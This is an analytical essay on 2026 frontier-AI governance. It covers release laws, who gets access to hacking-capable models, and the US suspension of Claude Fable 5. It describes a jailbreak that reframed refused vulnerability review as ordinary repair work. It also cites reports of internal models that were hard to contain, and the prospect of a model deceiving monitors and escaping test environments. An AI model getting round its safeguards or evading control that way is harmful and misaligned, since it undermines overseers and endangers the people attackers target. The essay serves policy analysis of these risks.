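California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to set and publish their own risk thresholds. *Trust but Verify* explains that because companies have much of the technical expertise, the law leaves them to design their risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own published rules, but it has no general power to block a release because those rules are too weak. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

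Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. A draft from December 2024, which Raman and colleagues quote, asked developers to describe the conditions under which they would not proceed because a risk was unacceptable. The final code, published in July 2025, also has developers define their own acceptance criteria and justify them. The EU differs from California mainly in the regulator's powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, including by restricting a model or ordering its withdrawal from the market.

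Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July 2026. The bill would treat risk reduction as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Developers would still choose the thresholds in their own frameworks. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether their protections met the standard.

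Congress would set the general test but leave private evaluators to do much of the weighing of a model's benefits against its risks. Deciding whether faster drug discovery outweighs a small chance of an epidemic takes more than technical skill. The bill partly makes up for the evaluators' lack of a mandate from voters through public oversight. A new under secretary of commerce would license them, check their independence from the industry, and revoke the licence of any whose methods had become obsolete. But voters could not remove an evaluator, and people harmed by its honest mistake could not sue it. The bill would make evaluators immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those over deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

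According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the act would let the secretary of commerce stop a model only if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, then a final order lasting 90, and would need a fresh finding to renew the final order. A model could therefore be off the market for up to 135 days on the original finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Anthropic's draft would have a judge act before a suspension instead of reviewing it afterwards.

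The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could overrule that officer, much as the FDA overruled its advisers. If the department had published methods for assessing the danger, the secretary would have to apply them in a written technical assessment before making a final finding, and attach that assessment to the order. Congress would receive every order. These requirements would make it easier to notice a suspension that went against the evidence, but would do less to expose cases where the secretary received a warning and wrongly issued no order.

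The larger gap, according to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), is that neither the FRONTIER Act nor the draft that preceded it requires the government or evaluators to decide, before a model is released, whether to block it. Sexton wants Congress to require such a review, carried out by licensed private evaluators or by CAISI, the government's testing centre. A public agency could use classified information more easily, but would be slower and more exposed to pressure from the White House. Private evaluators would be further from politics, but the companies they judged would be paying them. CAISI's budget is only $15 million, and Sexton thinks it needs at least $100 million a year under either system.

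| Arrangement | Who sets the acceptance criteria | Who can stop a release, besides the developer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Nobody has a general veto | In force |
| EU code and AI Act | The developer, subject to the Commission's review | The European Commission | In force |
| US executive order of June | No published criteria | Nobody, under the order itself | In force, with a secret framework |
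| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Congress sets a general test, developers set thresholds and licensed evaluators apply the test | The secretary of commerce, if the risk is imminent | Before Congress, with a revision under way |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The bill itself sets the limit for a suspension | A federal judge | A draft that Anthropic has promised to revise |

Both American proposals use SB 53's threshold for the size of harm needed to suspend a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. Cimino said Anthropic would rewrite the part that overrides state laws and was open to reconsidering the harm threshold.

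Overriding state laws also changes which voters have a say. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties on frontier developers in the areas it covers, including transparency about catastrophic risk. Supporters of a single national rule can argue that a model released in California is available everywhere, so Californians should not decide for the whole country. The coalition that wrote to the Senate wants a federal minimum that states may exceed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan's revised version moves toward this by overriding only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

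Other proposals give the decision to different people. Senators discussed a bill in September that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu plans to promote, would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Congress would make the most important decision itself by prohibiting a whole class of systems. The ban would have the clearest democratic authority of the three, but it would commit the country to a definition of superintelligence that legislators would have to get right in advance.

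Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. Any still pending when the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Those majorities are enough to pass a bill in the House, but they fall short of the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate and the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a presidential veto.

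## Who gets access, and in what form

Whoever decides on a release has more than two options, which differ in who can use the model and how far the developer can monitor and stop users.

| Arrangement | Can the developer undo it? | What can the developer monitor? | Who benefits first? | Who bears the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Yes, unless someone steals the weights | Its own staff's use | The company | The public, if the model is stolen or gets out of control |
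| Trusted access | Yes, by closing accounts | A known list of users | The chosen organisations and their customers | Anyone a careless or dishonest user could harm |
| Staged release | It can stop before the next stage | Each group as it joins | Early users | A growing share of the public |
| Public access through the developer's service | Yes, though many users may depend on the model by then | Requests and accounts, but not what people do with the answers | Anyone with an account | Everyone, including people who never use the model |
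| Open weights | No | Almost nothing after the download | Anyone with suitable hardware | Everyone, for as long as the model is useful to attackers |

Even a hosted release is only partly reversible. A developer can close a user's account, but it cannot take back an attack program the user has already saved. Releasing open weights is less reversible because the user also keeps the ability to make new attacks.

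The same evaluation result can imply very different expected harm depending on whether the developer hosts the model or publishes its weights. Suppose evaluators estimate a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability their tests missed, and that the ability would cause $50 million of harm a month. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it after one month, the expected harm is $5 million. If the developer publishes the weights and attackers find the model useful for two years, the expected harm is $120 million.

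Open weights also have advantages over a hosted service. A hospital can run the model without sending patient data to another company, researchers can study and modify its inner workings, and nobody can cut the users off. But a developer can publish a model after hosting it and can't undo publication, so doubt about the test results is a reason to start with hosting. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, suggest a period of closely monitored access when the evidence about a group of users is unclear.

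### One test result and two conclusions

Choosing an access arrangement is especially hard for models that can hack, because defenders and attackers want the same thing from them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

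These results support wide access, because the owners of vulnerable systems could use the model to find and repair their flaws, but also narrow access, because criminals could use it to find and exploit the same flaws. A better score on flaw-finding strengthens both arguments, so more tests of that ability would not settle which is stronger.

Other measurements would help. Suppose defenders need r days from getting a model to installing a repair, attackers need a days from getting it to launching an attack, and the defenders get the model h days earlier. Their systems are then exposed for

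r − a − h

days, or not at all if the result is zero or less. If a repair takes 60 days and an attack takes 10, releasing the model to everyone at once leaves systems exposed for 50 days. A head start of 50 days removes the exposure.

Early evidence from Mythos Preview suggests that repairing flaws took longer than finding them. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which have publicly readable code and are often maintained by volunteers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026), published on 22 May, reports that the model flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 were real and high or critical. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be confirmed.

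Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Anthropic expected many more patches soon because most of the reports were recent, and it thought it had missed some unannounced ones. But at 75 a month, fixing 3,900 flaws would take more than four years. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many rivals would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. To fix all 3,900 in that time, maintainers would have to patch between 325 and 650 a month.

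Companies that employ engineers to fix their own code moved faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product then running on a weaker public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A head start is therefore worth much more to a large company than to a volunteer project, unless someone also pays for the volunteers' repairs.

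The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the low number of patches. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he objected that Anthropic was asking outsiders to trust its data without the details, and he rejected its claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details of unrepaired flaws, and AISI's and Mozilla's results give its claim some outside support. But to judge whether the head start is working, outsiders need the repair figures more than the number of flaws found, and Anthropic was the main source of the repair figures.

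Tests of safeguards could help more in deciding who gets access. If a public version reliably helped people repair software and refused to help them attack it, there would be little reason to choose between wide and narrow access. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release, that it knew of no other developer that did, and that making safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with filters that also blocked some legitimate security work, which reduced the public version's value for defence.

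Changing the form of access can also reduce risk. Since August, business customers have been able to use Mythos 5 through Claude Security to scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't ask the model for an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because a malicious user has less opportunity to steer the model. Evaluators could test that claim by trying to make the product generate attacks.

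Testing cannot determine whose systems should come first. Suppose a developer has one place left on its access list and three applicants: a bank with 80 million customers, a water company that serves 2 million people, and two volunteers who maintain code used in a billion devices. Evaluators might estimate how many flaws each applicant's systems have and how many people an attack would affect, but someone would still have to compare the harm of stolen savings with that of unsafe water. Choosing between countries is even harder, because the American government answers to American voters, while a hospital in Kenya may need the protection as much as one in Ohio.

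### The lists for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6

Developers and the US government made several such choices in 2026.

| Date | Model | Who got access | Who chose them | Published grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | 11 outside launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Anthropic, in consultation with US security agencies on the larger group | They build or maintain critical software |
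| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | Anthropic, after US officials had approved a list of 111 | A successful attack on their code could be catastrophic |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies | OpenAI, with government approval | They are "trusted partners" |

Anthropic called its programme Project Glasswing. The announcement in April named twelve members, all American: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic itself, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

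Choosing well-known software suppliers was a sensible way to protect many people with a short list of partners, because a fix to Windows or Linux reaches users everywhere. It did less for organisations with their own unusual software, such as a regional power company. The June expansion added organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a clear measure of importance, but it favours large systems, since a national service in a country of 5 million people could meet it only if an attack also affected people abroad.

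The government had objected to an earlier plan to add about 70 organisations. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials worried about misuse and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the new users without slowing the government's own work with the model. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that computing power was "not a constraint". A safety evaluation can't help resolve this conflict between the public interest in protecting more systems and an agency's interest in fast service.

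The two sides also disagreed about who could add names. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic told officials it had added about 50 organisations to the list of 111 they had approved. The additions included a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

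People outside a closed list can also gain access to a model. A few members of a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was from what it knew of the company's past practices, Fortune (2026) reported. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. If it had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off its access afterwards.

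Giving more organisations access to a model protects more systems but makes the model harder to secure. If each organisation had an independent 0.1% chance a year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and 99% with 5,000. A developer that wants thousands of users therefore has to plan for leaks, for example by monitoring accounts and giving most users a less dangerous version.

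A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI announced that it was expanding its own cyber defence programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it is neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI proposed to rely on objective criteria such as identity checks, and to automate the process over time. Identity checks don't show what someone intends to do, so OpenAI still limited its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers at first.

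In June the government made OpenAI use a much shorter customer list than the company wanted. Before GPT-5.6 launched, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit its release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first request of its kind to an American AI company. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer.

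The company's test results had not required such a short list. The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and built parts of attacks on them, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model was below its Critical threshold and more useful for finding and fixing flaws than for attacking. But in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI also acknowledges that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gives this uncertainty as one reason for releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in phases.

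Both OpenAI and the government could therefore find support for their positions in the tests, but outsiders did not have the government's reasoning. OpenAI's announcement does not name the partners or explain how they were chosen, and says only that the company had shared their participation with the government. It adds that this process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others. *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a notice on OpenAI's forum, gave 9 July as the date for general release, so the restriction was due to last 13 days. Such a short delay has little effect on most users, but it also gives defenders little time to repair anything.

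### Responsible access policies

Two years earlier, Kembery and Reed had proposed a more orderly way to make these choices. They argued that developers' decisions about access were often ad hoc and opaque, and that safety frameworks did not fix this. OpenAI's framework at the time, for instance, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties without defining a trusted party. They also pointed out that a developer may prefer a form of access that attracts more paying customers even if it helps malicious users.

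Under one proposal, each developer would publish a responsible access policy as part of its safety framework. The developer would test what people can do with each style of access, such as chatting with a model, training it further or downloading its weights. It would separately assess the skills, resources and likely aims of each group of users. It would then combine these findings in an "access assessment matrix", with styles of access along one side and groups of users along the other. For example, a developer might give a government safety institute the weights, let trusted researchers train the model through its service, and let the public only chat with it.

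For a model that is very good at finding flaws, part of the matrix might look like this. The entries are invented.

| User group | Repairs and alerts only | Chat with safeguards | Direct use with fewer safeguards | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | Yes, for their own code | Yes, if the safeguards pass a set test | No | No |
| Verified security teams | Yes | Yes | Yes, with monitoring | No |
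| Government safety institutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Case by case, in a secure facility |

The developer would also commit in advance to conditions for widening access ("rolling forward") and withdrawing it ("rolling back"). In this example, it might open the next column to security teams after a month without serious misuse, and close it if someone published a jailbreak that worked on most requests. Kembery and Reed want developers to be especially careful with styles of access they can't withdraw, and to review refusals as well as approvals.

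A matrix of user groups and forms of access makes it easier to see what a test result applies to. A finding that novices can't use the chat window to attack a company is little evidence of what experts could do by retraining the model. The matrix also exposes the value judgements in access decisions, because readers can ask why one group gets access and another doesn't. People still have to make those judgements, and a developer could fill in the matrix to suit its sales plans.

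Anthropic adopted something similar in October, when it expanded its verification programme for security work to three levels. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains what each level allows and what applicants must prove.

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and checking flaws. Individuals can apply with a government identity document, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
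- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. Only organisations can apply, with evidence such as staff certifications, and up to 75 people in each can use it.
- Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids and aircraft software, for up to 25 people. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

Glasswing's members moved to Specialized Access. Applicants now know in advance what evidence they need, and they can reapply a week after being rejected. The published criteria make decisions more predictable but don't change who makes them. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and the American government helps review foreign applicants for the top level.

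### Objections to restricted access

Selective access gives a few companies power over everyone else's security. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and points out that both developers could restrict dangerous abilities while still selling them. A security company with access can offer its customers a service that a rival without it can't match. Developers can reply that giving everyone access would give criminals the same power. That justifies limiting access to a list, but not letting a company that profits from the list choose who is on it. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body, bringing together companies and public agencies, might eventually be the right place for this kind of work.

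Restriction also shuts out people who could make AI safer. Kembery and Reed warn that giving safety researchers too little access delays their work, which adds to future risk. US allies have a similar complaint. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost it days later when the US government banned foreign users. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that excluding allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence and trust that countries would need in a crisis.

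The government could reply that each additional country creates new chances for theft, and that an ally's companies may have owners or suppliers the government does not trust. Those risks are a reason to check organisations individually and impose security conditions, as Anthropic did with its June partners, but a weak reason to exclude a safety institute that already tests other frontier models securely. Researchers who study safeguards need different access from people who defend networks, and a matrix can provide for both.

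The last objection is that people denied access to one model will use another. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restrictions would put American companies at a disadvantage against China. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that two security evaluations found that Chinese systems matched the best American models on cybersecurity, and that use of open Chinese models had surged. An American model would add little risk beyond what those systems already pose, and restricting it would mainly hold back defenders.

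The strength of this objection depends on timing and on whether the results of those evaluations hold on real networks. Axios links the surge to customers' efforts to cut costs, so the surge doesn't show that restrictions drove them away. Even so, a developer's lead is temporary, and it is wasted if nobody repairs much software in that time. Restrictions should therefore have regular review dates, when evaluators compare the restricted model with the best freely available one. If the gap has closed, most of the safety argument for the list no longer holds, although each new generation of models may open the gap again.

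### Keeping a model inside the company

A developer's own staff can use a model that is never released to the public. In August Anthropic disclosed that its staff made heavy use of an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, work by AI agents and generating data, and that it had no plans to release the model. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

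By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep all future frontier models internal. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, who said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous and the article is not a survey, so it does not establish how many employees share these doubts. But neither company denied the problem in the replies Mills reports.

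Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Criminals can't sign up for an account to use an internal model, but a spy could still steal its weights, and the model could still act against its instructions while working on the company's own systems. Mills notes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

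Test results have different implications for internal use than for public release. If a model readily helps novices make weapons but reliably follows its developer's instructions, keeping it internal removes most of the risk. If it deceives its monitors and escapes from test environments, internal use may be among the most dangerous arrangements, because staff are likely to give it access to valuable code and let it help build its successor.

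Internal use also changes who benefits. A company that keeps its best model can use it to improve its products and speed up its research, while the public bears part of the risk and outside researchers can't examine the model. Mills reports that some people see a compromise in which frontier models stay inside the companies and outsiders get products built with them for business, science or mathematics. Claude Security already works roughly this way. Outsiders would get more of the benefit, but staff would still have the most direct access, so the developer would need rules for them too, such as who may use the model and which systems it may access.

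OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Slower releases would give defenders more time, but they would do little about the dangers of internal use unless the requirements also applied before OpenAI's own staff started using a model.

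## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government issued an order that led the company to switch the model off for all users worldwide. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The immediate cause was a jailbreak, and most of the public argument was about how serious the jailbreak was. But the two sides also disagreed about how good a public model's safeguards have to be, who has to prove that they fall short, and whether the government had the power to issue the order.

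### From launch to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a few Project Glasswing partners. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, none found a universal jailbreak. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports, citing one unnamed person close to the company, that the government had approved the release.

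Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of the safeguards. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read their report and outlined the method, according to Fortune (2026). The researchers gave Fable code with known flaws. It refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then turned its output into scripts by hand.

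The account of how the government learned of the jailbreak comes mainly from unnamed sources. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a White House call about something else, and then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. They said Jassy stressed that the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies, were a concern.

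On 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic said that the company had received no earlier warning and that the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it had taken both models offline for everyone by 10 p.m.

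Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington for talks that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had ended without an agreement, Herrera and Nolan report. Two days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions about the evidence and the legal basis for the order. On 23 June a customer sued to overturn it.

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a second letter let certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. The letter did not exempt Fable 5. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

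### The case for each side

Anthropic complied with the order but called it a misunderstanding. In its statement of 12 June, the company said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow finding. Anthropic argued that applying that standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers.

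David Sacks, who was still advising President Trump, gave the government's side on 13 June. He said he based his account on conversations with people inside and outside government, so at least some of it was second-hand. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken the barrier between the public model and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks said the administration acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Sacks denied any connection with Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

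A refusal and a 90-minute deadline could both have happened. Anthropic later blocked the method by training a new classifier. That would have been hard to do in an afternoon, so its only practical choice on 12 June was whether to withdraw the model.

The best argument for the government relies on Anthropic's judgement. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that the company had considered the version without safeguards too risky for the public. If people could easily bypass the safeguards, Fable could pose much the same risk. An official who heard on Thursday that someone had bypassed them might reasonably want the model offline until experts knew how much the method could bypass, since a few days without Fable would do less damage than a successful attack on a bank or a power grid.

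On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restrictions. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the signatories said that people could get the same results from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and Chinese models such as Kimi. They also said that security professionals had joked about Fable's strict filters on launch day. Some signatories had an interest in the outcome, since Nvidia was a Glasswing partner, but anybody with access to the other models could check the claim about them.

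### Whether the jailbreak unlocked serious abilities

*Redeploying Fable 5*, which Anthropic published on 30 June 2026, reports that in the company's own check, several weaker models found the same flaws that Amazon had reported Fable finding. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

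Anthropic did not mention the exploit code in its statement of 12 June, and it later described everything in the report as routine defensive work. Yet the list of blocked uses it published in July puts writing exploits in the high-risk category, which it aims to prevent Fable from assisting with. The safeguards therefore seem to have let through something Anthropic wanted to block, even if it gave an attacker nothing new.

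Moussouris was less troubled by this, saying in The Atlantic that the report showed "the model working as intended" for defence (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic gave Moussouris the report to appraise but did not pay for the opinion.

These retests are good evidence that Amazon had not demonstrated any ability unique to Fable. They are weaker evidence that the method could not unlock such an ability, because the published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. A model that finds an easy flaw when asked may also be able to find a hard one. Alex Stamos, a security specialist, told Axios that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and get back all its security bugs. He added that Amazon was not claiming otherwise, and that only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks.

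Further testing could have settled this part of the dispute almost completely. Evaluators could have collected tasks that Mythos 5 can do and other public models cannot, then tried Amazon's method on Fable with each task. If the method had failed on all 100 of 100 independent tasks, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate would have been about 3%. The government had access to both models through its testing centre, CAISI, so it could have run this experiment.

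### How good the safeguards have to be

Even if that experiment had shown that the method unlocked one moderately useful ability, the two sides would still have needed a rule for deciding whether to withdraw the model.

According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer can currently meet that standard, so Anthropic was right that requiring it would stop nearly all releases. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find jailbreaks, and it relied on monitoring and other protections to limit the damage.

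Sacks's argument suggests a more defensible rule, under which a developer must withdraw a public model if a bypass gives users the abilities that the developer had considered too dangerous to release. Most jailbreaks would not meet that condition. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak did not, but Sacks described it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). If both sides had accepted this rule, the tests would have determined whether Anthropic had to withdraw the model.

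They would first have had to agree on a baseline. Anthropic compared Fable with other models already on the market, so it gave no weight to an ability that GPT-5.5 also had. Someone who shared Jassy's reported worry about every frontier model could take the same retests as evidence that the government should examine GPT-5.5 too. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models, which is hard to justify if the danger was the ability itself.

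A later comparison makes the choice of Fable look even stranger. In July the research nonprofit FAR.AI tried the same set of known attack techniques on four leading models and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of them, but none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards by then, so the comparison did not test the June version. Jailbreaking a more capable model can also do more harm. Even so, a government trying to reduce the risk from jailbreaks would have had good reason to start with the models that were easiest to jailbreak.

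### Who had to prove what

Anthropic complained that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" and that Lutnick's letter contained no details of the security concern. The company had a written report that it believed was the basis for the order, but it could not be sure that officials had nothing else, so it did not know what it had to disprove.

Thin evidence can be enough for a short suspension. In the earlier example of a court hearing, suspending a model was the cheaper choice when the probability of danger was above about 5%. Suppose officials on 12 June thought there was a 20% chance that the jailbreak unlocked serious abilities. Taking the model offline would then have been reasonable. Next, suppose that evaluators found that weaker models could reproduce everything in the report, and that this result was 95% likely if the jailbreak was harmless but only 10% likely if it was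 serious. The probability of danger would fall to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 2.6%

which is under the cutoff, so the model should return. The figures are invented, but they show how someone could defend the order on its first day and still object to its eighteenth. Anthropic said on the first evening that other models could do the same things, and the open letter named several of them two days later. Officials had good reason not to take the company's word for it. But repeating a comparison on a handful of flaws should not take more than two weeks.

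Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were CAISI's job. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The only source here for CAISI's view is Anthropic, and the researchers may have formed that view after the order.

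In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), the House members asked which technical evaluations and red-team reports supported the order, who had prepared them, and whether the department had judged all models by the same standard. Better tests would have given Lutnick stronger answers, but they could not have determined how much evidence a government owes a company before it shuts down a product, or how soon the government must provide that evidence.

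### Export law as the instrument

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. The letter relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the other covers goods and technology that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

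The main legal objection is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown notes that three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under those rules, which suggests that its members thought the department could not yet regulate it.

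Commerce could reply that a rival with access to a model can take it through distillation, which means sending the model huge numbers of questions and training another system on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States excludes compiled software, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

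Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible. The export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's answers might qualify if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. Under this theory, a ban on all foreign access would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, so tests of those filters would matter in court. Neither those tests nor measurements of Fable's hacking ability would help a judge decide the other legal questions, such as whether Congress had given the department power over remote access.

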